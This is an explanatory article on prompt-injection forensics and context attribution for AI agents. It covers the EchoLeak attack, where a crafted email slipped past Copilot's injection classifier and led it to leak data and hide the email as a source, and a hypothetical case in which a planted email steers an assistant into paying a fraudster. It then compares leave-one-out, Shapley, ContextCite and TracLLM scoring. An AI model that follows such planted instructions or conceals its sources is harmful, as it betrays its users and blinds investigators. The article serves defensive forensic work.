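# Tracing a language model's output to the items in its context: attribution for prompt-injection forensics

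## Prompt injection and the investigator's question

Prompt-injection forensics traces something an AI system has already done, such as leaking a file or paying the wrong person, back to the piece of text that led it to do so. It is needed because AI assistants now read emails, web pages and stored notes for their users, and anyone who can write to one of those places can try to plant instructions for the assistant. The field belongs mainly to computer security, but some of its more ambitious methods come from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to work out how an exposure leads to a disease.

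### Language models, contexts and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this produces a whole reply or a command to another program.

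The context is the text the model reads at a given step. In a plain chat, it consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. In the products that investigators typically examine, it also includes search results, documents, emails and notes saved from earlier sessions. A context item is one separable piece of this text, such as a single email.

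*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that accomplishes tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. It does this through tool calls, in which the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs in an agreed format, such as a mailbox search and the words to search for. Ordinary code around the model, known as scaffolding, recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model reads that result before producing its next step. The context therefore grows as the agent works, and much of the new text comes from people other than the user.

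The scaffolding joins all of this into one sequence before the model runs. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) write the output as *Y* = *g*(*S* ‖ *C*₁ ‖ *C*₂ ‖ … ‖ *C*ₙ), where *g* is the model, *S* is the user's instruction, each *C* is a context item, and the double bar means that one string follows another. Developers can put tags around the untrusted items and train the model to give them less authority, which makes attacks harder, but nothing in the model enforces the boundary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains that a database engine can never treat a stored value as a command if the query is properly written, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the vulnerability.

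The same article gives the example of a recruiter's software that passes a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself. A candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

### Indirect prompt injection and EchoLeak

The attack in that example is indirect because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read while doing someone else's task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and other systems. An attacker can place text that human visitors can't see on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email the text directly to a chosen victim. Greshake and colleagues also warned that a compromised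 model could copy the injection into its long-term memory and read it again in later sessions. An investigator may then find that the harmful text entered the system in an earlier session than the one in which the harmful act occurred.

EchoLeak is a well-documented attack on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and chat histories. Researchers at Aim Security built the attack in January 2025, and it required only one email from outside the company. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how it worked. The researchers phrased the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so it got past Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. When the employee later asked Copilot about a business matter, Copilot's search pulled the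 email into the context beside internal documents. The model then followed the planted instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context, and placed it in a link. The employee's software loaded the link without a click, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on 11 June, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a real customer, so EchoLeak counts only as a demonstration.

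The most telling detail for forensics is that the researchers also included an instruction never to refer to the email, citing compliance, and Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer. An investigator would naturally start by asking the model where it got its information, and here that would have failed. The public record would not have helped much either. The official entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in a single sentence, and Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories omit the information that would show how and why the agent complied. An outsider cannot tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the planted commands from the user's request, or distinguished them and complied anyway.

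### Prevention, detection and forensics

Most research on prompt injection aims to stop it. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort the defences into prevention, detection and attribution. Prevention means training a model to ignore planted instructions or using a fixed policy to limit its actions. A detector labels incoming data as clean or contaminated. PIShield is a detector that applies a simple classifier to a language model's internal state. In its designers' tests, it missed 1.4 percent of contaminated inputs on average and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of clean ones.

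Even a perfect detector would not establish which context item caused a particular output. Wang and colleagues point out that a detector may show that a long context contains a malicious instruction without locating it. The instruction's presence also does not prove that the model acted on it. Forensics, which Zou and colleagues call attribution, starts with a bad output and looks for its source. A developer may have noticed the output in testing, a user may have complained about it, or a fact-checking system or a detector may have flagged it. Attribution here means a score or a claim about how much a given context item contributed to that output.

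Tracing an attack matters in practice because it shows what needs to be repaired. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked by its user to download some software and upload it to a code repository. Text on the download page induces the agent to register an attacker's access key and later to clear its working memory, while it continues the legitimate task. An auditor who examines only the last step finds just the wiped memory. By tracing further back, the auditor can find the key and revoke it.

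### A stranger's account

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper asks an assistant with access to the company's mailbox and bank account to pay this month's invoice from a printing supplier. The assistant searches the mailbox and reads four emails.

The first item is the supplier's genuine invoice, with its usual account number. The second is from a stranger posing as the supplier, who claims to have changed banks, gives a new account number, and tells any automated assistant handling the invoice to use it without asking for confirmation. The third is from a colleague whom the same stranger has already fooled, and who reminds the bookkeeper to pay and repeats the new number. The fourth is an unrelated newsletter. The assistant writes a short reasoning note that the supplier has new bank details, then calls the payment tool with the stranger's account. A week later the supplier asks why it hasn't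 been paid.

No component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and the payment tool did what it was built to do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) makes the general point that trusted, benign tools can produce an incident once someone has injected instructions into the agent calling them. Yao and colleagues distinguish the injection source from the injection point, which is the tool call that brought the source into the context. Here the source is the change-of-bank email and the point is the mailbox search. An investigator wants to identify both, because the company must delete the email and may also want to restrict the search.

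### What the records contain

In the best case, the investigator has a complete log. Yao and colleagues assume that the log contains the user's request, the model's written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. In the invoice case, it would contain the bookkeeper's request, the search, the full text of the four emails, the reasoning note and the payment call. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep all of this by default, together with the exact model version and its settings.

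Actual records often contain less detail. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's standard audit log records who used the assistant and when, identifiers for the files and emails it accessed, the model's name and version, and a true-or-false flag for whether an injection was detected in each accessed item. The flag would be false for an email that the detector missed, as it missed the EchoLeak email. The log also omits the full text of prompts and responses, which investigators have to fetch through separate compliance tools, according to TechInformed's account of Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for such investigations. From the audit log alone, the bookkeeper's company would learn that the assistant had opened four emails, but little about what effect any of them had.

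A log can also lack the detail an investigator needs. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) follows an analyst investigating a research assistant that had produced a report containing false information. The analyst could use the log of the assistant's steps to rule out a plain model error and tampered web pages, which left the assistant's own document store as the suspected source. But the log did not record which function call had fetched the poisoned file. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have let in untrusted content, and pruning them with the help of the log still left 1,518.

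Some evidence is out of the victim's reach or is soon deleted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that in ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that resembled EchoLeak, the request carrying the stolen data left from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in logs on the user's own machine. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

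Three further gaps bear directly on the choice of method:

- Weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, usually stay with the developer. An investigator without them cannot look inside the model that acted, and Wang and colleagues propose using an openly available one, such as Llama-3.1-8B, as a stand-in model.
- Reasoning may be hidden from everyone but the developer. Where it is available, Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so the assistant's note about new bank details is a piece of evidence and no confession.
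- Random seeds, the numbers that fix the software's random choices among likely tokens, often go unrecorded. Without the seed, a second run on identical text may end in a different payment or in none, which complicates any attempt at a faithful re-run.

### What an audit may ask

The question "Did the email cause the payment?" contains at least five separate questions, as an auditor who has to defend an answer will find.

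1. Was an instruction present? Someone with the full text of the emails can settle this by reading them. A list of email identifiers will not do.

2. Did the instruction change the action? This calls for a comparison with what the assistant would have done without it, and the exact sense of "cause" depends on how one sets up the comparison. The genuine invoice complicates matters, because without it the assistant might have paid nobody. Yao and colleagues raise this difficulty against methods that remove context and watch for a change: legitimate material influences the action as well, and turns up among the suspects.

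3. Would the instruction have sufficed alone? The colleague's reminder contains the same account number. If either email would have produced the payment by itself, the case is one of overdetermination, and an investigator who removes them one at a time will see the payment go through each time and may wrongly clear both.

4. By what route did it act? The email may have shaped the payment call directly, or it may have worked through the reasoning note. Had the assistant saved that note to memory, deleting the email would not end the danger.

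5. Was the action authorized? Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice and leaves it to look up her account number. The looked-up number has to influence the transfer, and the transfer is still the one the user wanted. What information shaped an action and whether the user permitted it are therefore separate matters, and the bookkeeper permitted a payment to the supplier only.

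The investigator can establish presence by reading the record, and authorization depends on what the user and the company had agreed to. The three questions in between are causal, and three families of methods address them. In ablation, the investigator removes or replaces a context item, runs the model again and measures how much the output, or its probability, changes. Attention methods use the weights that the model already computes for how much each token's representation draws on other tokens, and treat the items with the largest weights as the likely sources. Path-specific analysis, borrowed from epidemiology, splits an item's total effect by the route it takes. For example, it can separate the stranger's influence that passed through the reasoning note from the influence that did not.

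## What it means to say that a document caused an output

An investigator who reports that the change-of-bank email caused the payment could be making any of several claims, some of which may be true while others are false. The differences between these claims are clearest when two items push an assistant toward the same action, as they did in the invoice case.

Let B be the stranger's change-of-bank email and C be the colleague's reminder, which repeats the stranger's account number. The genuine invoice and the newsletter stay in the mailbox throughout. Suppose the investigator runs the assistant many times with both B and C, with each alone, and with neither, and counts how often it pays the stranger. The rates below are invented.

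| Emails in the mailbox | Probability that the assistant pays the stranger |
|---|---|
| B and C | 0.96 |
| B without C | 0.94 |
| C without B | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

"Email B caused the payment" could mean that B was necessary, so the stranger would have got nothing without it. That looks doubtful, because C alone produces the payment nine times in ten. It could also mean that B was sufficient, so it would have produced the payment without C. The rate of 0.94 supports this second reading.

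The sentence could also mean that B contributed a certain share, which can be compared with C's. The size of that share depends on the rule for dividing credit, because either email alone raises the probability of the payment by about 0.9, while both together raise it by only 0.95. Or the sentence could mean that B was an actual cause, one of the events that in fact brought about this payment, whether or not something else would have done so without B. This is probably what most people mean when they ask what made the assistant do it, and it is by far the hardest of these ideas to define.

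### Effects of causes and causes of effects

The company can use the rates in the table to predict the effect of adding or removing an email. But it already knows that B was in the mailbox and that the money went to the stranger, and it wants to know whether B's presence caused the transfer.

Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, trace this distinction back to John Stuart Mill and argue that the two problems need different tools. Their main example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The women had to establish both general causation, meaning that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and specific causation, meaning that it caused a particular woman's diabetes. Dawid and Musio take these two requirements from *Fitting Science into Legal Contexts* (2014) by Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg.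 The court found no general causation at the three lower doses and left the question open for the highest. In the two cases chosen for closer review, it held that the women could not establish specific causation.

Experiments suit the general question of whether a drug can cause an illness. A woman deciding whether to take Lipitor can use data on similar patients to estimate her risk of falling ill. Once she has taken the drug and fallen ill, both events are known, and the uncertainty is about whether one caused the other. Courts often apply the "but for" test, which asks whether she would have stayed well but for the drug, but nobody can observe what would have happened if she had never taken it. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Differential Etiology* that scientists mostly study groups, so an expert witness on specific causation usually has to rely on the same group data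 that established general causation.

The investigator of an AI agent is in a better position than the Lipitor court. She can rerun the assistant on the same mailbox as often as she likes, whereas no patient can relive the same three years without the drug. Still, repeated runs only give her rates, and she is investigating a single payment.

She also has to choose what "without B" means. Dawid and Musio point out that a patient who has taken 80 milligrams for three years could ask about taking no drug, a lower dose or a shorter course, and that each question is about a different imaginary world. In the invoice case, B could be missing, or an email with the correct account number could replace it. A third option is that the stranger never wrote to anyone, in which case C would be missing too, because the colleague would have had no false number to repeat.

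### The probability of necessity and its bounds

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave necessity and sufficiency exact definitions in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data can pin them down. Let *x* stand for "B is present" and *y* for "the assistant pays the stranger", and let *x*′ and *y*′ stand for their opposites. A subscript marks what someone has imposed, so *y*′ with the subscript *x*′ means that no payment would follow if B were absent. Then:

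- Probability of necessity: PN = P(*y*′ₓ′ | *x*, *y*). Given that B was there and the payment happened, this is the probability that there would have been no payment without B.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′). Given that B was absent and no payment happened, this is the probability that adding B would have produced one.

The probability of necessity fits the but-for question, because it considers only episodes like the one under investigation. Rates alone can't fix its value. To see why, take 1,000 episodes with C in the mailbox. In 960 of them the assistant would pay if B were present, and in 900 it would pay if B were absent, but the rates leave open how far those two groups overlap. The two extreme possibilities are:

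| What the assistant would do | B necessary as rarely as possible | B necessary as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Pay with or without B | 900 | 860 |
| Pay only with B | 60 | 100 |
| Pay only without B | 0 | 40 |
| Pay in neither case | 40 | 0 |

Both columns fit the observed rates perfectly. Of the 960 episodes that end in payment when B is present, B was necessary in at least 60 and at most 100. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 60/960 = 0.0625 and 100/960 = 0.104. Tian and Pearl's general formula is

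max[0, P(*y*|*x*) − P(*y*|*x*′)] / P(*y*|*x*) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(*y*|*x*), P(*y*′|*x*′)] / P(*y*|*x*).

They proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or a different kind of data. More runs would make the four rates more precise but would not narrow the gap between the bounds. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the same point about court cases, where even the best possible data on the effects of causes give only a range for the probability of causation.

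If we assume that B never prevents a payment that would otherwise have gone through, the row "pay only without B" is empty and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.0625. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. An auditor would have to defend it, and it may well be false here, since a second message about new bank details could lead a cautious model to refuse the payment.

Dawid and Musio describe another option, in which random outcomes are drawn again in the imagined world. With the mailbox held fixed, the answer is then the rate at which the assistant fails to pay when B is absent, which is 0.10. They call the choice of what the real and imagined worlds share "a matter of imagination rather than science". For a language model, that choice includes whether to hold the software's random draws fixed. Knowing the intermediate steps can also help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation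 with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how even a partly known causal structure tightens the bounds.

The formula also requires that there be no confounding, which means that B's presence must carry no information about how the assistant was going to respond anyway. An investigator meets this condition if she adds and removes B herself in the recorded mailbox, but may not if she uses rates measured elsewhere. Tian and Pearl illustrate the problem with a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who were not given it, so the drug seems to account for only an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. Together, the figures imply that everyone who chose the drug and died would have lived without it, because all the patients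 who were going to die anyway had avoided it. An auditor who used a rate measured on other companies' mailboxes could be misled about this one in the same way.

The probability of necessity is much higher when the investigator treats B and C as a single cause. Its lower bound is (0.96 − 0.01)/0.96, or about 0.99, and its upper bound is 1, so without the two emails the stranger would almost certainly have got nothing. Each email was also close to sufficient on its own. In a mailbox without C, the probability of sufficiency for B is between 0.94 and 0.95, and in a mailbox without B, the probability of sufficiency for C is about 0.90. The output was therefore overdetermined, with a high probability of necessity for the pair and a low one for each email.

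### Why an excess fraction is not a probability of causation

The lower figure for B, 0.0625, is what epidemiologists have long called the excess fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. Researchers usually compute it as 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the risk ratio, is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Here RR is 0.96/0.90, or about 1.07. It would be a mistake to read the excess fraction as the probability of causation and report that B had a 6 percent chance of having caused the payment. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, called this misreading one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make, and found it in judicial precedents and legislation.

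Part of the error is mistaking a lower bound for an estimate. Courts have often required a risk ratio above 2, which guarantees a probability of necessity above one half if there is no confounding. Dawid and Musio stress that the probability of necessity can also exceed one half when the risk ratio is 2 or less. If an email raised the chance of a payment from 0.30 to 0.50, the risk ratio would be 1.67, but the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.40 to 1. In the invoice case, the upper bound is low only because C made the payment so likely anyway.

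An item can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes a hypothetical group of former soldiers exposed to radiation in a weapons test. Within twenty years, 24 of them develop leukemia, six in the last five years. Suppose the radiation brought every case forward by five years. Without it, six of the cases would have fallen outside the twenty years, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 0.25, even though the radiation contributed to all 24. If instead the radiation caused six cases outright and had nothing to do with the other 18, the excess fraction is still 0.25, but the radiation contributed to only those six. Even data from a perfect comparison group could not distinguish the two scenarios, because they differ in how the radiation acted biologically.

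Greenland and Robins also describe a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death even if the shell would have killed him anyway. By the same reasoning, the upper bound of 0.104 limits only the probability that B was necessary, not the probability that it contributed, since the assistant may have acted on B in many of the episodes where C would have led it to the same account.

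The term "probability of causation" makes this worse because it has two meanings. Greenland and Robins use it for the chance that an exposure contributed to an outcome, while Dawid and Musio use it for the probability of necessity. If an audit uses the term without defining it, readers can't tell which probability is meant, and for B the two may be very different.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, tried to define what it means for one particular event to cause another. They describe a situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable's value from the others. A simple model of the emails has three variables: whether B is present, whether C is present, and whether the assistant pays the stranger. In its equation, the assistant pays if B or C is present. Halpern and Pearl work through a case with this structure, in which two arsonists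 drop matches in a dry forest and either match alone would have burned it down.

Leaving out some detail, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables, possibly contrary to fact, under which the outcome depends on the event. Take the event away and the outcome disappears. Put it back and the outcome returns, even if the altered variables go back to their real values.
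3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, so "B arrived and the newsletter arrived" does not count.

Email B passes the test. With email C removed, the assistant pays if B is present and does not pay if B is absent. With B present, it still pays when C is restored. The same argument applies to C, so each email is an actual cause of the payment, although neither was necessary.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later restricted the second condition. An investigator may now hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. C was in the mailbox, so she can no longer treat it as absent, and B alone is no longer a cause. The cause is B and C together, and each email is "part of a cause". Halpern considers this an advantage because the revised definition distinguishes a fire that either of two matches could start from one that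 needs both.

The revision also handles pre-emption, where one cause produces the effect before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it first, so Billy's hits nothing. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock hits nothing and suppose that Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is the cause and Billy's is not. An investigator could reason the same way if the log recorded that the assistant had read B, settled on the account number and never opened C. In the invoice case, though, all four emails were in the context before the assistant wrote its reasoning note, so the order of events cannot rule out B or C as a cause.

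These equations are deterministic, but B alone fails to produce the payment 6 times in 100. Halpern and Pearl account for chance by assigning probabilities to the background conditions, which for a language model include the software's random draws. Out of 1,000 equally likely sets of draws, 960 end in payment when both emails are present. B alone fails to produce the payment in 60 sets, and payment happens with neither email in 10. Even if all 70 of those sets were among the 960, B would meet the original definition in the remaining 890. B was therefore an actual cause with a probability of at least 890/960, or 0.93, and it was necessary with a probability of at most 0.104. Under Halpern's revised definition, with only these three variables, B is a cause by itself exactly when it was necessary, and it is part of a cause in most of the other episodes.

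The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example (with lightning in place of one arsonist) to record whether the fire came from the match only, the lightning only or both. The match and the lightning then each become a full cause, even under the revised definition. If he adds only a variable for "match without lightning", the lightning becomes the sole cause and the match is not even part of one. An investigator who added only a variable for "C without B" could likewise clear C entirely and blame email B. Halpern regards this sensitivity as a merit, and Halpern and Pearl argue that the dispute should be about which model represents the situation better. That seems fair, but auditors then have to publish their model along with their verdict. There is also no agreed definition of actual causation. In *Causal Sufficiency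 and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) calls the Halpern and Pearl definitions by far the most influential, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them, and prefers a different one.

Practical tools can miss these distinctions. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) cites Halpern and Pearl as the inspiration for a system that diagnoses failed agent runs. The system replaces one step at a time, tries three corrected versions of each, and marks the step as causally responsible if any version turns failure into success. It found repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs on four sets of test tasks, which is useful to a developer. But its test of responsibility is a but-for test on single steps. Applied to the emails, this kind of test would usually find neither B nor C responsible. It would also mark the payment call as responsible, because correcting the account number there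 fixes the outcome, even though the false number came from somewhere else.

### An honest finding for the two emails

With the rates in the table, the investigator could defend a finding along these lines:

The change-of-bank email and the colleague's reminder together caused the payment. If both had been absent, the probability that the assistant would not have paid the stranger is about 99 percent or more. Either email would probably have been enough by itself. If only the change-of-bank email had been absent, the probability that the assistant would not have paid is between 6 and 10 percent. Each email was very probably a contributing cause under Halpern and Pearl's original definition. We cannot tell from the rates which email the assistant relied on.

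She should not write that the change-of-bank email was "6 percent responsible", or that it was probably not a cause. If the company accepts that the colleague got the false number from the stranger, she can say more firmly that the stranger caused the payment than that either email did, because neither email would exist without the fraud. Deleting only the change-of-bank email would not fix the problem, since the assistant will still pay the stranger nine times in ten if the bookkeeper repeats the request.

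## Ablation: removing an item and measuring the change

The investigator can fill in the invoice table by ablation. Auditors like this method because it is an experiment on the input the model actually read. If the payments stop when she removes an email, she has observed an effect of removing it and needs no theory of what happens inside the network. But a real context may hold hundreds of items, so she also needs a rule for turning her measurements into a score for each one. The usual rules give very different scores even for two emails.

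### Three scores from one table

Let *N* be the set of *n* items under suspicion, and let *v*(*R*) be the probability of the output when the items in *R* are the only suspects left in the context. In the invoice case the suspects are B and C, and everything else stays in place. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe three ways to score an item *i*:

- Leave-one-out score: *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*). This is the fall in probability when the investigator removes *i* and keeps the rest.
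- Single-item score: *v*({*i*}). This is the probability when *i* is the only suspect present.
- Shapley value: the sum, over every set *R* of the other suspects, of (|*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*R* with *i*) − *v*(*R*)). This is the average gain from adding *i*, taken over all the orders in which the items could arrive.

Emails B and C can be added to the context in two orders. If B is added first, it raises the probability of the payment from 0.01 to 0.94, a gain of 0.93. If B is added after C, it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.96, a gain of 0.06. B's Shapley value is the average of the two gains.

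| Score | Email B | Email C |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06 | 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02 |
| Single-item | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Shapley | (0.93 + 0.06)/2 = 0.495 | (0.89 + 0.02)/2 = 0.455 |

The scores differ because they measure each email's effect against a different background. Leave-one-out measures the effect of B with C present, when B adds little. This is a measure of necessity, and dividing 0.06 by 0.96 gives the lower bound on the probability of necessity, 0.0625. The single-item score measures the effect of B with C absent, so it is close to a measure of sufficiency. The Shapley value averages over both backgrounds, and the two emails' values add up to 0.95, the total rise they produce together. It is therefore a rule for sharing credit, and an auditor's claim that B was "52 percent responsible" depends on accepting that rule.

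Wang and colleagues give an example of each simpler score failing. Suppose a model reads that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie, and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither sentence supports the conclusion alone, so both get low single-item scores. Leave-one-out fails when either item is enough on its own. If a planted instruction tells the model to give 22 April 2025 as a television release date, and a genuine page gives the same date, removing either one changes almost nothing. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which ranks retrieved passages to decide which to keep, reports the same leave-one-out failure when passages repeat each other.

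Exact repetition is the extreme case. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose a method related to leave-one-out that scores an item by the information it adds about the output once the rest of the context is known. In their example, someone gets the same directions to a café from two people, and they want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none. But they prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. This keeps repetition from inflating an item's importance, as they intend, but it would be dangerous in a fraud investigation, because a stranger could bring the score of a change-of-bank email down to zero by sending it twice.

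The scores also differ in how much computation they need. Leave-one-out needs one run per item and one more for the full context. An exact Shapley value needs a run for every subset, so four emails take 16 runs and twenty take over a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore restricts exact values to small sets of documents. By the paper's own account, its less compute-intensive approximation treats documents as independent, which is unrealistic when a search has gathered them to answer one question.

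In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that in theory lets leave-one-out run with much less computation. If the output responds smoothly as tokens are gradually suppressed, the algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error of about ε, using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε model evaluations regardless of context length. They prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better, and they tested theirs on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. This would help an investigator with a very long log, but B's leave-one-out score would still be only 0.06, even if estimated accurately.

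### Scoring the recorded output or generating a new one

An investigator can measure *v* in two ways. She can feed the model the altered context followed by its original output, and read off the probability it gives to each token of that output. Or she can let the model write a new output from the altered context and check whether it pays the stranger again. The rates in the invoice table come from the second method.

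Scoring the recorded output takes a single pass. It requires no random sampling, so it can detect very small effects. Researchers usually work with logarithms because the probability of a long output is tiny. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the common form of the leave-one-out score: log *p*(*Y* | full context) − log *p*(*Y* | context without *i*), where *Y* is the recorded output and *i* is the removed item.

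The drawback is that this measures the probability of particular words. The assistant's recorded note mentions the new bank details that B announced. With only C in the mailbox, the assistant might write a different note and still pay the same account. B would then get a high score for the recorded text even though the assistant would have paid the stranger without it. If the investigator scores only the payment call, the recorded note stays in the context and may still carry B's influence after she removes B.

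Generating new outputs measures what the company cares about, but it takes many runs. If she runs the assistant 100 times with both emails and 100 times without B, she should expect a gap of 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.036, so chance could easily hide it. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.011, but C's score of 0.02 would still be hard to tell from zero. For models that don't reveal token probabilities, Wang and colleagues generate a new output and compare it with the recorded one using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Two payment calls that differed only in the account number would score as nearly identical, so an auditor of payments would do better to compare the account numbers.

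Converting the scores into shares can create further errors. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* divides each positive leave-one-out score by the sum of the positive scores, and classes an item with less than an equal share as mostly covering what the model had learned in training. The log scores for B and C are 0.065 and 0.021, or shares of about 75 and 25 percent. If they were the only two items, the rule would put C in that class, although the model could hardly have learned the stranger's account number in training. C's share is low because B contains the same number. Wang and colleagues suggest checking prior knowledge more directly, by measuring the output's probability with no context at all. The rate of 0.01 with neither email provides much the same check here.

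### ContextCite: many random ablations and a linear fit

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, remove many items at once, at random. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, normally sentences.
2. Keep or delete each source with probability one half, and score the recorded output under what remains. Repeat this with new random deletions, 32 times in the basic version.
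3. Convert each probability *p* to its logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, but logits can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

The method can work with fewer ablations than there are sources because a statement usually depends on only a few of them. In one example, 32 ablations sufficed for a context of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

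Random deletion also helps with overdetermination. B and C are both missing in about a quarter of the runs, so the investigator sees the payment disappear. If all four combinations occur equally often and we ignore the penalty, B gets a weight of 4.16 and C a weight of 3.61, so the investigator would notice both. The fit is poor, though, because the linear model adds the effects of the two emails, which mostly duplicate each other. It predicts a payment rate of 0.76 with B alone, where the true rate is 0.94, and 0.65 with C alone, where the true rate is 0.90.

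More copies make this worse. If five emails repeated the account number, all five would be missing from only one random ablation in 32, on average. An investigator who ran 32 ablations would have more than a one-in-three chance of never seeing the payment disappear. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few ablations and checking whether the fitted model predicts them. Any auditor who uses the method should do this.

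They also tested it on prompt injections, counting how often the planted text received the highest score. This happened in 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85 percent of 22 computer-optimised attacks on the same model, and 90 of 91 optimised attacks on Llama-3-8B. The main text's figure of over 95 percent seems to be pooled and dominated by the Llama attacks.

One of ContextCite's apparent errors involved an encyclopedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, in which the researchers had planted a string of characters to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. ContextCite gave the highest score to a genuine sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused after the researchers removed the planted string, so ContextCite had apparently found the real cause.

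### TracLLM: searching by groups

TracLLM is designed for contexts of hundreds of passages, where Shapley values require too much computation. The user chooses how many passages, *K*, the tool should return. With 200 passages and *K* = 5, it first divides the context into eight groups of 25 and scores each group as if it were a single item. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the ten halves and again keeps the top five. It repeats this until each remaining group is a single passage.

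Wang and colleagues added two refinements. For the Shapley score, TracLLM averages only the largest 20 percent of an item's gains, because a gain such as B's 0.06 when it arrives after C is a poor measure of what B can do. With just two orders, that would leave the larger gain, 0.93 for B and 0.89 for C. The second refinement runs the search with single-item, leave-one-out and Shapley scores, doubles the leave-one-out scores, and gives each passage the highest of its results. B would end up with 0.94 and C with 0.90.

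Both refinements raise the scores of passages that matter only in some combinations, which helps an auditor list the passages that may have caused the output. But the scores are no longer shares of credit, as Shapley values are, because they don't add up to the total effect. The final scores for B and C sum to 1.84, although the emails together raise the probability by only 0.95. An auditor can use TracLLM's scores to rank items but should not report them as shares of responsibility.

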